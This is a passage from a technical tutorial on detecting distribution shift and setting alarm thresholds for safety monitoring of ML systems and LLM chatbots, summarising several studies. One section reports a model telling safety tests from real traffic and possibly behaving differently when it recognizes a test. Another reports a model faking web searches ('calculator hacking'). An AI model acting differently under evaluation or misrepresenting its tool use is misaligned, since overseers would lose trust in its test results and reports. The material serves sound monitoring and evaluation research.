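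Ranking shifts by W1 always ranks them correctly by harm if they differ only in the amount of one harmful change. By the dilution identity, doubling a new source's share of traffic doubles W1, and also doubles the rise in the unsafe rate. An experiment that adds increasing amounts of one dangerous kind of input should therefore find that W1 and harm increase together, but one that compares different kinds of change could find any relation between them.

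### How new inputs change misbehaviour rates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measures the effect of new inputs on safety without computing a distance between input distributions. OpenAI's researchers took users' conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another language model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the results of a tool. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

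They express the error of each forecast as a factor. Forecasting 10 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure is 20 is an error of 2×, and so is forecasting 20 when the real figure is 10. To find out where the errors for GPT-5.4 came from, they compared its misbehaviour rates under three conditions:

| Source of the prompts | Environment | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
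| GPT-5.2's deployment | Simulated | |
| GPT-5.4's deployment | Simulated | Effect of the new inputs |
| GPT-5.4's deployment | Real | Effect of the environment |

GPT-5.4 wrote the replies in all three rows, so the difference between the first two is the effect of covariate shift. The difference between the last two resembles conditional shift, because similar prompts lead to different outcomes, for example when a simulated tool responds differently from the real one.

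The largest forecast error was 21×, for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect match, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

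Comparing prompts could not have revealed the environment errors, because the prompts did not cause them. Even the effect of the inputs could be hard to detect with W1. A 2.5-fold rise in a misbehaviour, from 10 to 25 cases per 100,000 replies, adds only 0.015 percentage points to its rate. With L = 0.5, the Lipschitz bound allows such a rise once W1 reaches 0.0003, far below the toy version's chance level of about 0.0066 for samples of 2,000 messages. The same 2.5-fold rise would take the retailer's chatbot from 0.5% to 1.25%, which is over its limit.

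More recent prompts gave better forecasts. Across three models, the average error was 1.75× with recent OpenAI traffic and 2.44× with WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is consistent with forecasts getting worse as inputs move further from those seen in deployment. But the comparison covers only two sources of prompts, which differ in more than age, and both figures include errors from the environment. In 63.9% of comparisons, forecasts based on WildChat were still right about which of two models would misbehave more.

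Ordinary prompts also predicted changes better than hard ones. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by at least 1.5× from one model to the next. Simulated deployment predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while a test set of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour predicted it in 7.

For GPT-5.4, however, simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the researchers' preregistered statistical test showed no advantage (p = 0.66). The same kind of test favoured simulation over the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results. These results all come from successive chat models from one company. The researchers warn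 that they provide little evidence about a model with substantially new abilities or tools, which users might use in new ways.

### Telling tests from real use

The same study measured how easily a language model can tell safety tests from real traffic. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read the full record of each conversation or task and labelled it as an evaluation or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but 5.38% of those from real traffic.

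This detector works as a classifier two-sample test that needs no training. The gap between its two rates, 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.93, is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the tests and real traffic. A distance of 1 would mean no overlap. On an equal mix of test and real inputs, the detector would be right about 97% of the time.

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Like the invisible character in the earlier example, a file name can separate two samples almost perfectly while barely changing their embeddings, so the result does not measure W1. It also does not show that the model is less safe in real use.

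It does show that a model could behave differently in tests if it looked for the same cues. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, r(x) jumps between test prompts and real ones, and the Lipschitz constant must be large enough to cover that jump.

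Simulated deployments were much harder to distinguish from real use. The detector labelled at most 14% of them as evaluations, which was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real traffic. A stronger detector might still find a difference.

The researchers used a similar test to improve their simulated tools. They showed a detector real and simulated continuations of the same sessions, drawn from about 120,000 in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex. With a basic simulator, the detector mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had tuned both the simulator and the detector over eight rounds, so a new detector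 might do better. A retailer could use the same check on its test environment, which comparing prompts alone would not assess.

### Prompt shift and the quality of answers

Seegmiller and Preum measured the size of a shift and its effect on answer quality rather than safety. They sorted the English prompts in WildChat by time, user type and location. They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models, and tested them in 192 combinations of training and test data. In each combination, GPT-4o compared two models' answers to 100 test prompts. Both models had the same base, but one was trained on other prompts, while the "oracle" was trained on data that included the tested group or period.

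The main measure of shift was MAUVE, which sorts embeddings into clusters and compares how much of each sample falls into each cluster. Unlike W1, it ignores how far apart the clusters are. Higher values mean the samples are more similar.

| What differed | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
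| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

MAUVE does not rank these losses correctly. User types differed slightly less than time periods on this measure, but the loss rate across user types was twice as high. Locations differed far more than user types, but the loss rates for the two were almost the same.

The design of the comparison can explain much of this. The model trained on months 0 to 2 and tested on month 5 was compared with an oracle trained on a random sample from months 0 to 5. About half of the oracle's training prompts came from months 0 to 2, and only a sixth came from month 5. In the comparisons for types of user and locations, all of the oracle's training prompts came from the tested group and none of the other model's did. The oracle therefore had a much larger advantage in those comparisons, whatever the distance. A loss rate of 87% is also close to the maximum, so a larger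 shift could not raise it much.

The ranking looks better when the kind of shift stays the same. As the gap between training and test months grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise. Part of this trend may come from the experiment's design, because the two models' training data overlap less as the gap grows. Among locations, Tokyo and California had unusually similar prompts, with a MAUVE of 0.54. The model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's, compared with an average of 88%.

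The results for user types and locations are also surprisingly one-sided for models with the same base. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but heavy users' templated prompts may have left near-copies of test prompts in the oracle's training data. Those near-copies would help the oracle for reasons mostly unrelated to the distance between groups.

None of these loss rates measures safety. GPT-4o judged helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the prompts came from a version of WildChat without toxic conversations. A judge using these criteria could prefer the more dangerous of two answers because it was more detailed.

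A comparison with an oracle also cannot show whether a model has got worse. Suppose the retailer trained a second chatbot on messages from its Spanish-speaking customers. The new chatbot might write better Spanish and win 88% of comparisons, even if the original's rate of unsafe replies had stayed at 0.5%. To measure how much the shift had reduced safety, the retailer would have to compare the original chatbot's unsafe rates on the old and new messages.

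### Distance and classifier errors

Studies of classifiers come closer to such a comparison because they count errors. SafeML, the monitor that compares features one at a time, builds on a 2020 finding that a classifier's accuracy tends to fall as the distance from its training data grows. Farhad and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a driving simulator, training three classifiers to recognize a safe, moderate or dangerous driving style. They then separated the test points each classifier got right from those it got wrong. The average Wasserstein distance to the training sample was 3.5 to 4.9 times as large for the wrong points as for the right ones.

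The group of misclassified inputs was smaller, which by itself makes its estimated distance larger, but the difference remained when both groups had the same number of points. This shows that the classifiers made more mistakes on unusual data. However, both groups came from the same test set, so the result could occur without any shift. It does not establish that a deployment window with a larger distance contains more errors.

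A second test was closer to real monitoring. SafeML had to raise an alarm for batches of 120 frames that a classifier got entirely wrong, but not for batches in which it got at least 80% right. The test left out batches in between, which should make the task easier. SafeML separated the two kinds of batch reasonably well for moderate drivers, but much less well for dangerous ones, who drove above the speed limit and ignored every traffic sign. No alarm threshold could fully separate the two kinds.

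On photographs of traffic signs, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. Farhad and colleagues had left one type of sign out of the training data, and most of the errors were on that type. They computed the distances from features in the classifier's last layer, which are more closely related to its decisions than raw pixels. The separation is encouraging for detecting a single new source of errors, where distance should correspond to harm.

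Comparing several different sources gave the opposite result. *Detecting the Machine* took five detectors trained to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from human ones and tested them on answers by five other language models. It measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and ChatGPT's, after reducing the embeddings to 64 dimensions and treating them as Gaussian, as in the Fréchet approximation. It measured harm as the fall in a detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random AI-written answer above a random human one.

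The negative rank correlation mentioned earlier was −0.369 (p = 0.070), and on a second set of questions it was −0.322 (p = 0.117). Neither result is significant at the 5% level, and the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest because the 25 combinations of detector and language model contain only five different distances. The paper also reports the Fréchet distance as a cross-check. As the paper defines it, this is the square of the 2-Wasserstein distance, so it produces identical ranks and adds no independent evidence.

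The relation also varied between detectors. For four of the language models, these are the results of two detectors, based on BERT and DeBERTa:

| Model that wrote the answers | Distance from ChatGPT | Loss of AUROC, BERT (points) | Loss of AUROC, DeBERTa (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 5.0 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 2.3 | −4.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | −0.3 | −3.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.93 | 0.6 | −2.6 |

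A negative loss means that the detector did better than on ChatGPT's answers. BERT's loss was largest on the nearest of the four models. DeBERTa improved on all four, but by less as the distance grew. The relationship between distance and loss was therefore nearly opposite for the two detectors.

One likely reason is that the distance does not show the direction of the change. Detectors make more mistakes on answers that resemble human writing, but answers can differ from ChatGPT's by being either more or less like human writing. A small shift towards human writing may therefore reduce accuracy more than a large shift away from it. The detectors also use different features, so a shift that lowers one detector's accuracy may raise another's.

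### Using the model's outputs

A model's outputs can help show whether a shift has raised or lowered its accuracy, because they reflect its confidence in each answer. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) use this to test whether a classifier's accuracy has fallen on unlabelled data. They compute 12 signals from the outputs, such as the highest class probability, and fit a model that uses them to estimate the probability that each answer is correct. The average of these probabilities is an estimate of accuracy, which they compare between the test data and the new data. They do not use a Wasserstein distance.

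Their statistical test assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, and the classifier is rated suitable only if the data give enough evidence against that assumption. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". This suits a safety certification better than a permutation test, which raises no alarm when there is too little evidence.

Pouget and colleagues ran almost 29,000 experiments, with a margin of zero, on satellite images from different years and regions. In about 8,400 of these, accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, and the filter never labeled the classifier suitable. It sometimes labeled the classifier suitable after smaller falls. When accuracy had risen by more than 3 points, it correctly labeled the classifier suitable at least 80% of the time. The experiments are far from independent, because they reuse 46 sets of images and three trained classifiers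 in different combinations. Pouget and colleagues also tested the filter on a classifier of toxic comments, but only with comments from the original distribution, so this test provides little evidence about shifts in text.

The retailer would need to detect much smaller changes, because its chatbot's observed unsafe rate is only half a percentage point below the limit, a sixth of the fall in accuracy that the filter detected reliably. The estimated probabilities can also be wrong after a shift. If they overstate accuracy on new data by half a point, the filter can miss a fall of that size even with unlimited data. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample of new data to correct for this, though they did not do so in their experiments. They also note that the filter covers only covariate shift and average accuracy, which makes it unsuitable where a single failure can be serious.

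*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein distance, but to compare a detector's outputs with the labels in its training data. Suppose half of the training echoes came from real targets, such as ships. The detector then gives seven of ten new echoes a 90% probability of being a target and the other three a 10% probability. Its average confidence in its classifications is 90%, which suggests an error rate of 10%.

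If half of the new echoes are also targets, however, the detector has reported two too many, so at least 20% of its answers are wrong. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It pairs the ten outputs with five labels of 1 and five labels of 0 at the lowest total cost:

| Pairs | Output | Label | Cost of each pair | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
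| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The average transport distance is 2.6/10, so the estimated error rate is 26%. The ground distance measures how wrong an answer would be, so a larger transport distance means more estimated errors. Because there are only a few classes, the estimate also avoids the high chance level of text embeddings.

Zang and colleagues tested this on radar recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, in calm to rough conditions. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70, for 560 estimates in total. With two classes, the estimates were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points, or 2.2 points for a version that limits the influence of extreme transport costs. Confidence-based methods were off by 27 to 32 points. These averages weight low and high error rates equally, so a method that is accurate only when the detector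 works cannot score well. With five classes, the errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points, compared with 31 to 38 for the other methods.

The method assumes that class proportions stay the same. This is plausible when only the sea gets rougher, but not for a filter that sorts prompts into attacks and harmless messages. Suppose attacks made up 1% of the training data and now make up 5% of traffic, and the filter still classifies every prompt correctly with full confidence. The method would match four out of every 100 prompts with the wrong label and give an error rate of 4%, although the true rate is zero. A change in the mix of prompts, the shift the retailer most needs to understand, would look like a failure of the filter.

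A reply's safety can also depend on who reads it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate advice on health and personal finance from three leading chatbots on a scale from 1 to 7. The same advice scored about 5 ("safe") when the rating model had no information about the user, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a low income, large debts and little support. The study is exploratory and did not check the ratings against human experts. But if a chatbot's users become more vulnerable and keep asking the same questions, its replies can become less safe without a change in the distribution of prompts or replies.

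## Setting the alarm threshold and responding to an alarm

A measured distance is useful only if the retailer has decided in advance which value should raise an alarm and what will happen next.

### Three possible thresholds

The retailer could set the alarm at the shift budget, at a distance that unchanged traffic rarely reaches, or at a distance that accompanied harm in the past. In the toy version, with 2,000 messages in each sample, these choices give very different values:

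| Threshold | Value | Error it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Shift budget | 0.003 | Relying on a certified limit that no longer holds |
| 95th percentile of distances between random splits of the reference set | 0.016 | Raising an alarm when nothing has changed |
| Distance at which an earlier shift broke the limit | 0.104 | Misjudging shifts that resemble the earlier one |

The budget protects the retailer only if the retailer compares it with an upper confidence limit on W1 and the Lipschitz constant is valid. If the retailer compared each week's estimate with 0.003 instead, it would get an alarm in about 70% of weeks even if traffic never changed.

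To find the second threshold, the retailer repeatedly draws two groups of 2,000 messages from a larger reference set, measures the distance between them, and takes the value that only 5% of the distances exceed. Unlike the permutation test, this method works before the window arrives. However, random draws spread weekdays, holidays and product launches evenly over both groups, so the groups differ less than two ordinary weeks do. Distances between past weeks would include the variation between weeks.

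The third threshold requires graded replies from an earlier shift. If the retailer had graded replies during a previous hot summer, it would have seen the unsafe rate pass 1% when W1 reached about 0.104. An alarm set at that level would detect the next hot summer with few false alarms. It would miss the questions about used batteries, which exceed the limit at a W1 of 0.0144, and it would go off for the harmless switch to Spanish, which has a W1 of 0.24.

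How many false alarms to accept depends on what each error costs. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, lay out the possible outcomes as an event tree. It branches on whether a shift occurs, whether the detector notices it and whether the model's answer is correct, and each final branch can carry a cost. The method needs to know how often shifts really occur, so it corrects the observed share of alarms, a, for the detector's errors:

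share of shifted inputs = (a − f) / (d − f),

where f is the false alarm rate and d is the share of real shifts that the detector catches. The same formula works for weeks. If 4 of the retailer's 52 weekly windows raise an alarm, f is 5% and d is 80%, the estimate is 3.6%, or about two weeks. On five image datasets, the resulting estimates of a model's accuracy were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. The correction also assumes that the retailer knows d, which differs greatly between the hot summer and the battery questions.

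### Between confirming and withdrawing

The retailer needs an upper confidence limit on W1 below the budget to confirm that the certified limit still holds, and a lower confidence limit above the budget to conclude that the bound no longer supports the certification. If the budget lies between the two limits, the retailer can draw neither conclusion.

Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, show that a lower limit on a distance can be much easier to obtain than an upper limit. For total variation, if the two samples fall into any fixed set of inputs at clearly different rates, the distributions differ by at least that much. A useful upper limit is practically impossible for continuous data, because the two samples have no points in common and so can't rule out that the distributions don't overlap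 at all. Hore and Barber prove that any upper limit valid for all distributions must equal 1, the maximum, with a probability at least as high as its confidence level. This holds even if the distributions are identical, the data are one-dimensional and the samples are huge. To get around this, they add the same kind of random noise to both samples before comparing them.

When inputs lie in a bounded space, samples can give an upper limit on W1 that is below its maximum value, but the general limits from the section on estimation are too wide to confirm the certification. In the toy version with 2,000 messages per sample, the retailer would need an estimate above about 0.144 to withdraw support using the matching lower limit. The required estimate would fall to about 0.024 if the retailer chose a function on separate data and applied it to 1,000 fresh messages from each period.

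A safety score makes both conclusions possible. In the toy version, where its budget was 0.0015, an estimate below about 0.0008 would confirm the limit and one above about 0.0023 would justify withdrawing support. Real scores usually vary more, which widens the gap between these thresholds. *Bounding quantiles of Wasserstein distance between true and empirical measure* (2019) shows that for scores between 0 and 1, the worst case is a distribution split evenly between the two ends. By its approximation, a sample of n scores in that case is within a Wasserstein distance of 0.98/√n of the distribution it was drawn from, with 95% confidence. For 2,000 messages that is 0.022, about 15 times the budget.

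The retailer should therefore plan for three outcomes. The original workflow for SafeML, the monitor that compares features one at a time, is similar. It accepts the model's output when the distance is below a minimum threshold, collects more data when the distance is slightly above it, and calls in an operator when the distance is well above it.

### How SafeML chooses its sample size and threshold

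The original workflow left both numbers to the user. Farhad and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing them:

1. Measure the difference between training and test data with Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation.
2. Use a power analysis to find how many samples would reveal a difference of that size, and add a margin.
3. Measure the distance between misclassified test points and a sample of the training data. This is the starting threshold.
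4. Raise the threshold in steps of 0.1 standard deviations, recording how many real failures and how many false alarms remain, and choose a suitable step.

In the driving simulator, the power analysis gave at most 91 samples. Multiplying by 1.3 gave about 120, or four seconds of video at 30 frames per second.

The procedure makes the choices explicit, but 120 frames from four seconds of driving are nearly identical, so they carry much less information than 120 independent samples. The difference between training and test data also may not resemble the shift a monitor has to catch. The retailer would do better to start from the smallest shift that matters. In the toy version, it would need about 120,000 messages per sample to detect a shift equal to the budget with 80% power.

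An alarm can also be one piece of evidence among several. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a lead vehicle at a set distance. A neural network reads the speed limit signs. For each sign, SafeML measures the Wasserstein distance between the image's pixel values and those of training images of the predicted sign, separately for red, green and blue. It then converts each distance into a p-value using a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the distance varies by chance.

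The cut-off is 0.01, but the paper gives conflicting rules for applying it. The formula flags an image if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or lower, while the text below it first requires a deviation in all three channels and then in only one. If one is enough, the false alarm rate can be as high as 3%. For the misclassified signs that the paper lists in detail, every p-value was below 0.01, so both rules flag them.

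The flag is then an input to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. The network assigns probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". When the speed was within the recognized limit and SafeML raised no flag, "fully safe" was the most likely state at 42.47%. When SafeML raised a flag, "critical ML failure" became the most likely at 54.08%, and the vehicle switched to simpler cruise control. These percentages are calculated from probabilities built into the network and are not measured failure rates.

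Two of the eight flagged examples were false alarms, in which the network had read the sign correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider this acceptable because the fallback does little harm. Some false alarms are to be expected because even a normal photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than a whole collection.

### Window length and delay

A longer window gives the test more power but delays the result. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) measures this trade-off on queries to language models. In a model extraction attack, someone sends a model many queries and trains a copy on its answers. Each query may look ordinary, so the detector tests a whole window of traffic. It embeds the queries and uses MMD, the kernel distance described earlier, to compare the window with batches of past traffic. The alarm threshold is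 the 95th percentile of the distances between ordinary batches, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

With windows of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged 59.0% of windows in which attackers sent 5% of the queries, 93.7% when they sent 10%, and all when they sent 25% or more. It flagged only 0.3% of ordinary windows, although the threshold was set to allow 5%, probably because it averages each window's distance over 20 reference batches. Averaging makes extreme values rarer than in the single comparisons used to set the threshold. A competing method flagged more of the windows with 5% attack queries (70.5%), but it also flagged 14.2% of ordinary windows.

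Liu and colleagues also varied the window length on five of the fourteen datasets. At an attacker share of 5%, windows of 100 queries raised an alarm only 1.2% of the time, while windows of 1,500 did so 74.4% of the time. If the attack continues and the windows are independent, an alarm takes about 83 short windows on average, or 8,300 queries. It takes about 1.3 long windows, or 2,000 queries, so the longer window is faster as well as more reliable. Short windows are faster when the shift is large. When half of the queries came from an attacker, the detector caught nearly every window at any length, so a short window would raise the alarm after 100 queries instead of 1,500. The retailer could run daily and monthly windows side by side, though this would require more tests.

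The reference set has to stay clean. When Liu and colleagues mixed 1% of attack queries into it, detection of traffic with 5% attacks fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, detection fell to 0.3%, and 62.7% of ordinary windows raised an alarm because the reference set now matched traffic with 5% attacks. A retailer that replaced its reference set every month could miss a slow shift in a similar way. If the share of overheating prompts rose by one percentage point a month, the distance between consecutive months would be only 0.012, below the 0.016 threshold. After 15 months the share would be 20%, as in the hot summer. The retailer should keep the certified reference set until it has graded replies to the prompts in a new one.

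### Repeated tests

If the retailer runs 52 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, and the expected number is between two and three. Real weekly tests share a reference set, so they aren't fully independent, and an unusual reference set could cause false alarms week after week.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, a weekly test raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.05/52, or about 0.00096. The lowest possible p-value from a permutation test with 999 shuffles is 0.001, so that test could never raise an alarm. The retailer needs at least 1,039 shuffles. The stricter threshold also reduces the test's power. In the toy version, the chance of detecting a rise in overheating prompts from 5% to 7% in a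 given week falls from about 80% to less than a third.

A sequential method updates its evidence after every message and needs no fixed number of tests. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat monitoring as a series of bets that the traffic has changed. Before message t arrives, the monitor chooses a function f that should be higher for new kinds of message, using only earlier traffic. It then updates its total M, which starts at zero:

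M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) · (1 + λ · r_t), with r_t = f(message t) − average of f over a calibration set.

The constant λ is the size of the bet and is small enough to keep M from becoming negative. The alarm goes off when M reaches a chosen level A.

If nothing has changed and the calibration average is exact, r_t is zero on average, whatever function the monitor chose. M then grows by an average of one per message, so its average value when the alarm goes off is at most the average number of messages before the alarm. The alarm goes off only when M is at least A, so false alarms are on average at least A messages apart. A retailer that samples 2,000 messages a week can therefore limit false alarms to about one a year by setting A to 104,000.

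Suppose f is 1 for messages about overheating and 0 for all others, and λ is 0.5. If 5% of the calibration messages are about overheating, each new overheating message multiplies M by 1.475, and every other message multiplies it by 0.975. At a 20% share, as in the hot summer, M would reach 104,000 after roughly 150 to 200 messages, less than a day of sampling. A real monitor would need longer because it would first have to identify overheating as the change.

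Zhou and colleagues tested monitors that learn f from the data. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest monitor used a language model to propose yes/no questions about what might have changed, and soon selected the question of whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A monitor that used a fixed direction in embedding space was slow, even though the direction was based on written examples about ambience. In another test, a hospital's software for drafting clinical notes had received an update. A monitor based on embeddings detected the change faster than the one based on questions, because the update changed the whole structure of the notes, but hospital staff found the questions more useful for deciding what to do.

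The guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 examples were enough in their experiments, but a year without false alarms is harder to achieve. If overheating messages made up 4% of the retailer's calibration set instead of the true 5%, r_t would be slightly positive on average, and M would probably reach 104,000 long before the end of the year. The method also assumes that messages are independent, so the retailer should use only one from each conversation.

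Other sequential methods, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Many earlier methods of this kind rank each new input among all inputs seen so far. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that inputs from after a shift then join the comparison group and make later ones look normal. It describes a method that avoids this by using a fixed reference set. If the retailer grades replies continuously, it can apply the same kind of betting to the unsafe rate, as in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025).

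### Responding to an alarm

The retailer should first check whether the logs contain duplicates or gaps, whether a filter has changed, and whether the encoder still produces the same embeddings for its fixed set of test texts. These checks take minutes, and any of these problems would make the distance meaningless.

If the data are sound, the transport plan helps locate the change. The retailer can sort the plan's pairs of reference and new messages by distance and read the new messages in the pairs with the largest distances. It can also add up the distances for each language, product or topic to see how much each group contributes to W1. For the battery questions in the toy version, 24 of the 2,000 pairs would account for the whole distance.

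On full embeddings, the two inputs in every matched pair are some distance apart, so a group can contribute to the total distance even when traffic hasn't changed. The retailer should therefore compare each group's share of the total with its share when the distance is computed between two samples of unchanged traffic. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, warn that the transport plan alone may not explain why a distance is large. They offer a method that attributes the distance to input features as well as to groups of data.

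Next, people grade a sample of replies. Grading replies to the messages that moved furthest in the transport plan shows whether the new traffic is dangerous, but the unsafe rate among those replies does not apply to all traffic. To estimate the overall rate, the retailer also has to grade some replies to the remaining messages and weight each group's unsafe rate by its share of traffic.

In the meantime, the retailer can restrict the chatbot by sending questions on the affected topic to staff, giving a fixed safety notice or returning to an earlier version. Restricting one topic is usually a small enough step to take before the grading is finished.

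Old test results may still be useful after reweighting. In a study of request sorting, Priye and colleagues changed the share of requests that fell outside the system's scope, which was 6.25% in the evaluation data. The system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, chosen so that at least 90% of its answers are correct. When the out-of-scope share rose to 30%, they compared three ways of setting the threshold:

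| Threshold based on | Share of answers that were correct | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Old results, unweighted | 0.753 | not given |
| Old results, weighted by the exact new shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Old results, weighted by estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |

Reweighting with exact weights brought the system back to its 90% target, but it answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, it answered more requests but missed the target. Reweighting inputs does not correct a conditional shift. In the study's simulation of a 5% conditional shift, new labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At a 10% shift, no threshold passed, so the system answered no requests.

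Reweighting also requires that the original evaluation included some inputs of the new kind. If it contained no battery questions, reweighting can't estimate how well the system answers them, and the retailer has to run new tests.

Optimal transport can supply weights when there are no clear categories. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use it to evaluate a new language model with human ratings of an older model's replies. A cheap automatic judge scores the new replies, and the human ratings correct the judge:

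estimate = average judge score on new replies + Σ wᵢ · (human rating − judge score on old reply i).

The weights wᵢ minimize the Wasserstein distance between the weighted old replies and the new ones. Since the weights are free to vary, the best transport plan matches each new reply with the nearest old one, so an old reply's weight is the share of new replies closest to it. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm.

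They estimated how often people would prefer a model's replies to those of its competitors. With a weighted panel of small judges, these were the average errors in percentage points:

| Model under evaluation | Transport weights | Equal weights | One large judge, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.0 | 7.5 | 22.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 | 13.9 | 15.9 |

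The improvement is clear, but the method addresses a different problem from the retailer's because it assumes that the model has changed and the prompts still come from the same distribution. The same weights could in principle correct for new prompts, but Xiang and colleagues did not test this. The judge's errors must also vary smoothly across the embedding space, and the accuracy depends on the intrinsic dimension, as it does for W1. Errors of 1 to 10 percentage points are also too large for a limit of 1%.

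### Official monitoring duties

Once the European Union's AI Act rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 72 will require the provider of such a system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, to check that it still complies with the Act. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that the system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Neither article specifies a distance, a sample size or an alarm threshold. An ordinary customer-support chatbot would usually not count as high-risk.

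Arshadizadeh and colleagues report that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the SafeML method. The specification is voluntary, so the citation does not require anyone to use SafeML.

### The hot summer from alarm to decision

In July, the retailer's weekly permutation test with 1,999 shuffles gives a p-value of 0.0005, below the corrected threshold of 0.00096. The lower confidence limit on W1 is 0.15, fifty times the budget, so the bound no longer supports the certification.

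The logs are complete and the encoder's test texts have the same embeddings as before. In the transport plan, 300 of the 2,000 pairs join a routine reference message to a new message about an overheating device, and the other pairs have hardly moved. The same day, the retailer starts sending overheating questions to staff. The chatbot still drafts replies to these questions, but customers do not see the drafts.

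Reweighting the original test to 20% overheating prompts gives an unsafe rate of about 1.4%. But the test contained only 100 such prompts, so their true unsafe rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 11.5%, and the overall rate could be between roughly 0.6% and 2.7%. We therefore cannot tell from the old results whether the chatbot exceeds its limit.

The retailer therefore grades 1,000 drafts about overheating and 1,000 routine replies, and finds 60 unsafe ones in the first group and 2 in the second. Weighted by each group's share of traffic, the overall unsafe rate is 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 0.2% = 1.36%, with a 95% lower limit of about 1.04%. This result is conclusive because overheating drafts made up half the sample instead of 20%. A random sample of 2,000 replies would have contained about 27 unsafe ones, which is within the inconclusive range of 13 to 28.

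The retailer withdraws the certification for general use. For routine questions, the original 4 unsafe replies among 1,900 still give an upper bound of 0.48% on the unsafe rate, so the chatbot can keep answering those. The filter that sends overheating questions to staff will miss some. If it misses one in ten, the unsafe rate among the messages the chatbot answers is about 0.35%.

The retailer then revises the chatbot's instructions on overheating and tests the new version on 1,000 fresh prompts from each group. The chatbot passes if it gives at most 3 unsafe replies in each group, which would show with 95% confidence that both unsafe-reply rates are below 1%. The limit then holds for any mix of the two topics, as long as the prompts within each topic stay the same. When the weather cools and W1 jumps again, the retailer will only need to check that no new topic has appeared.
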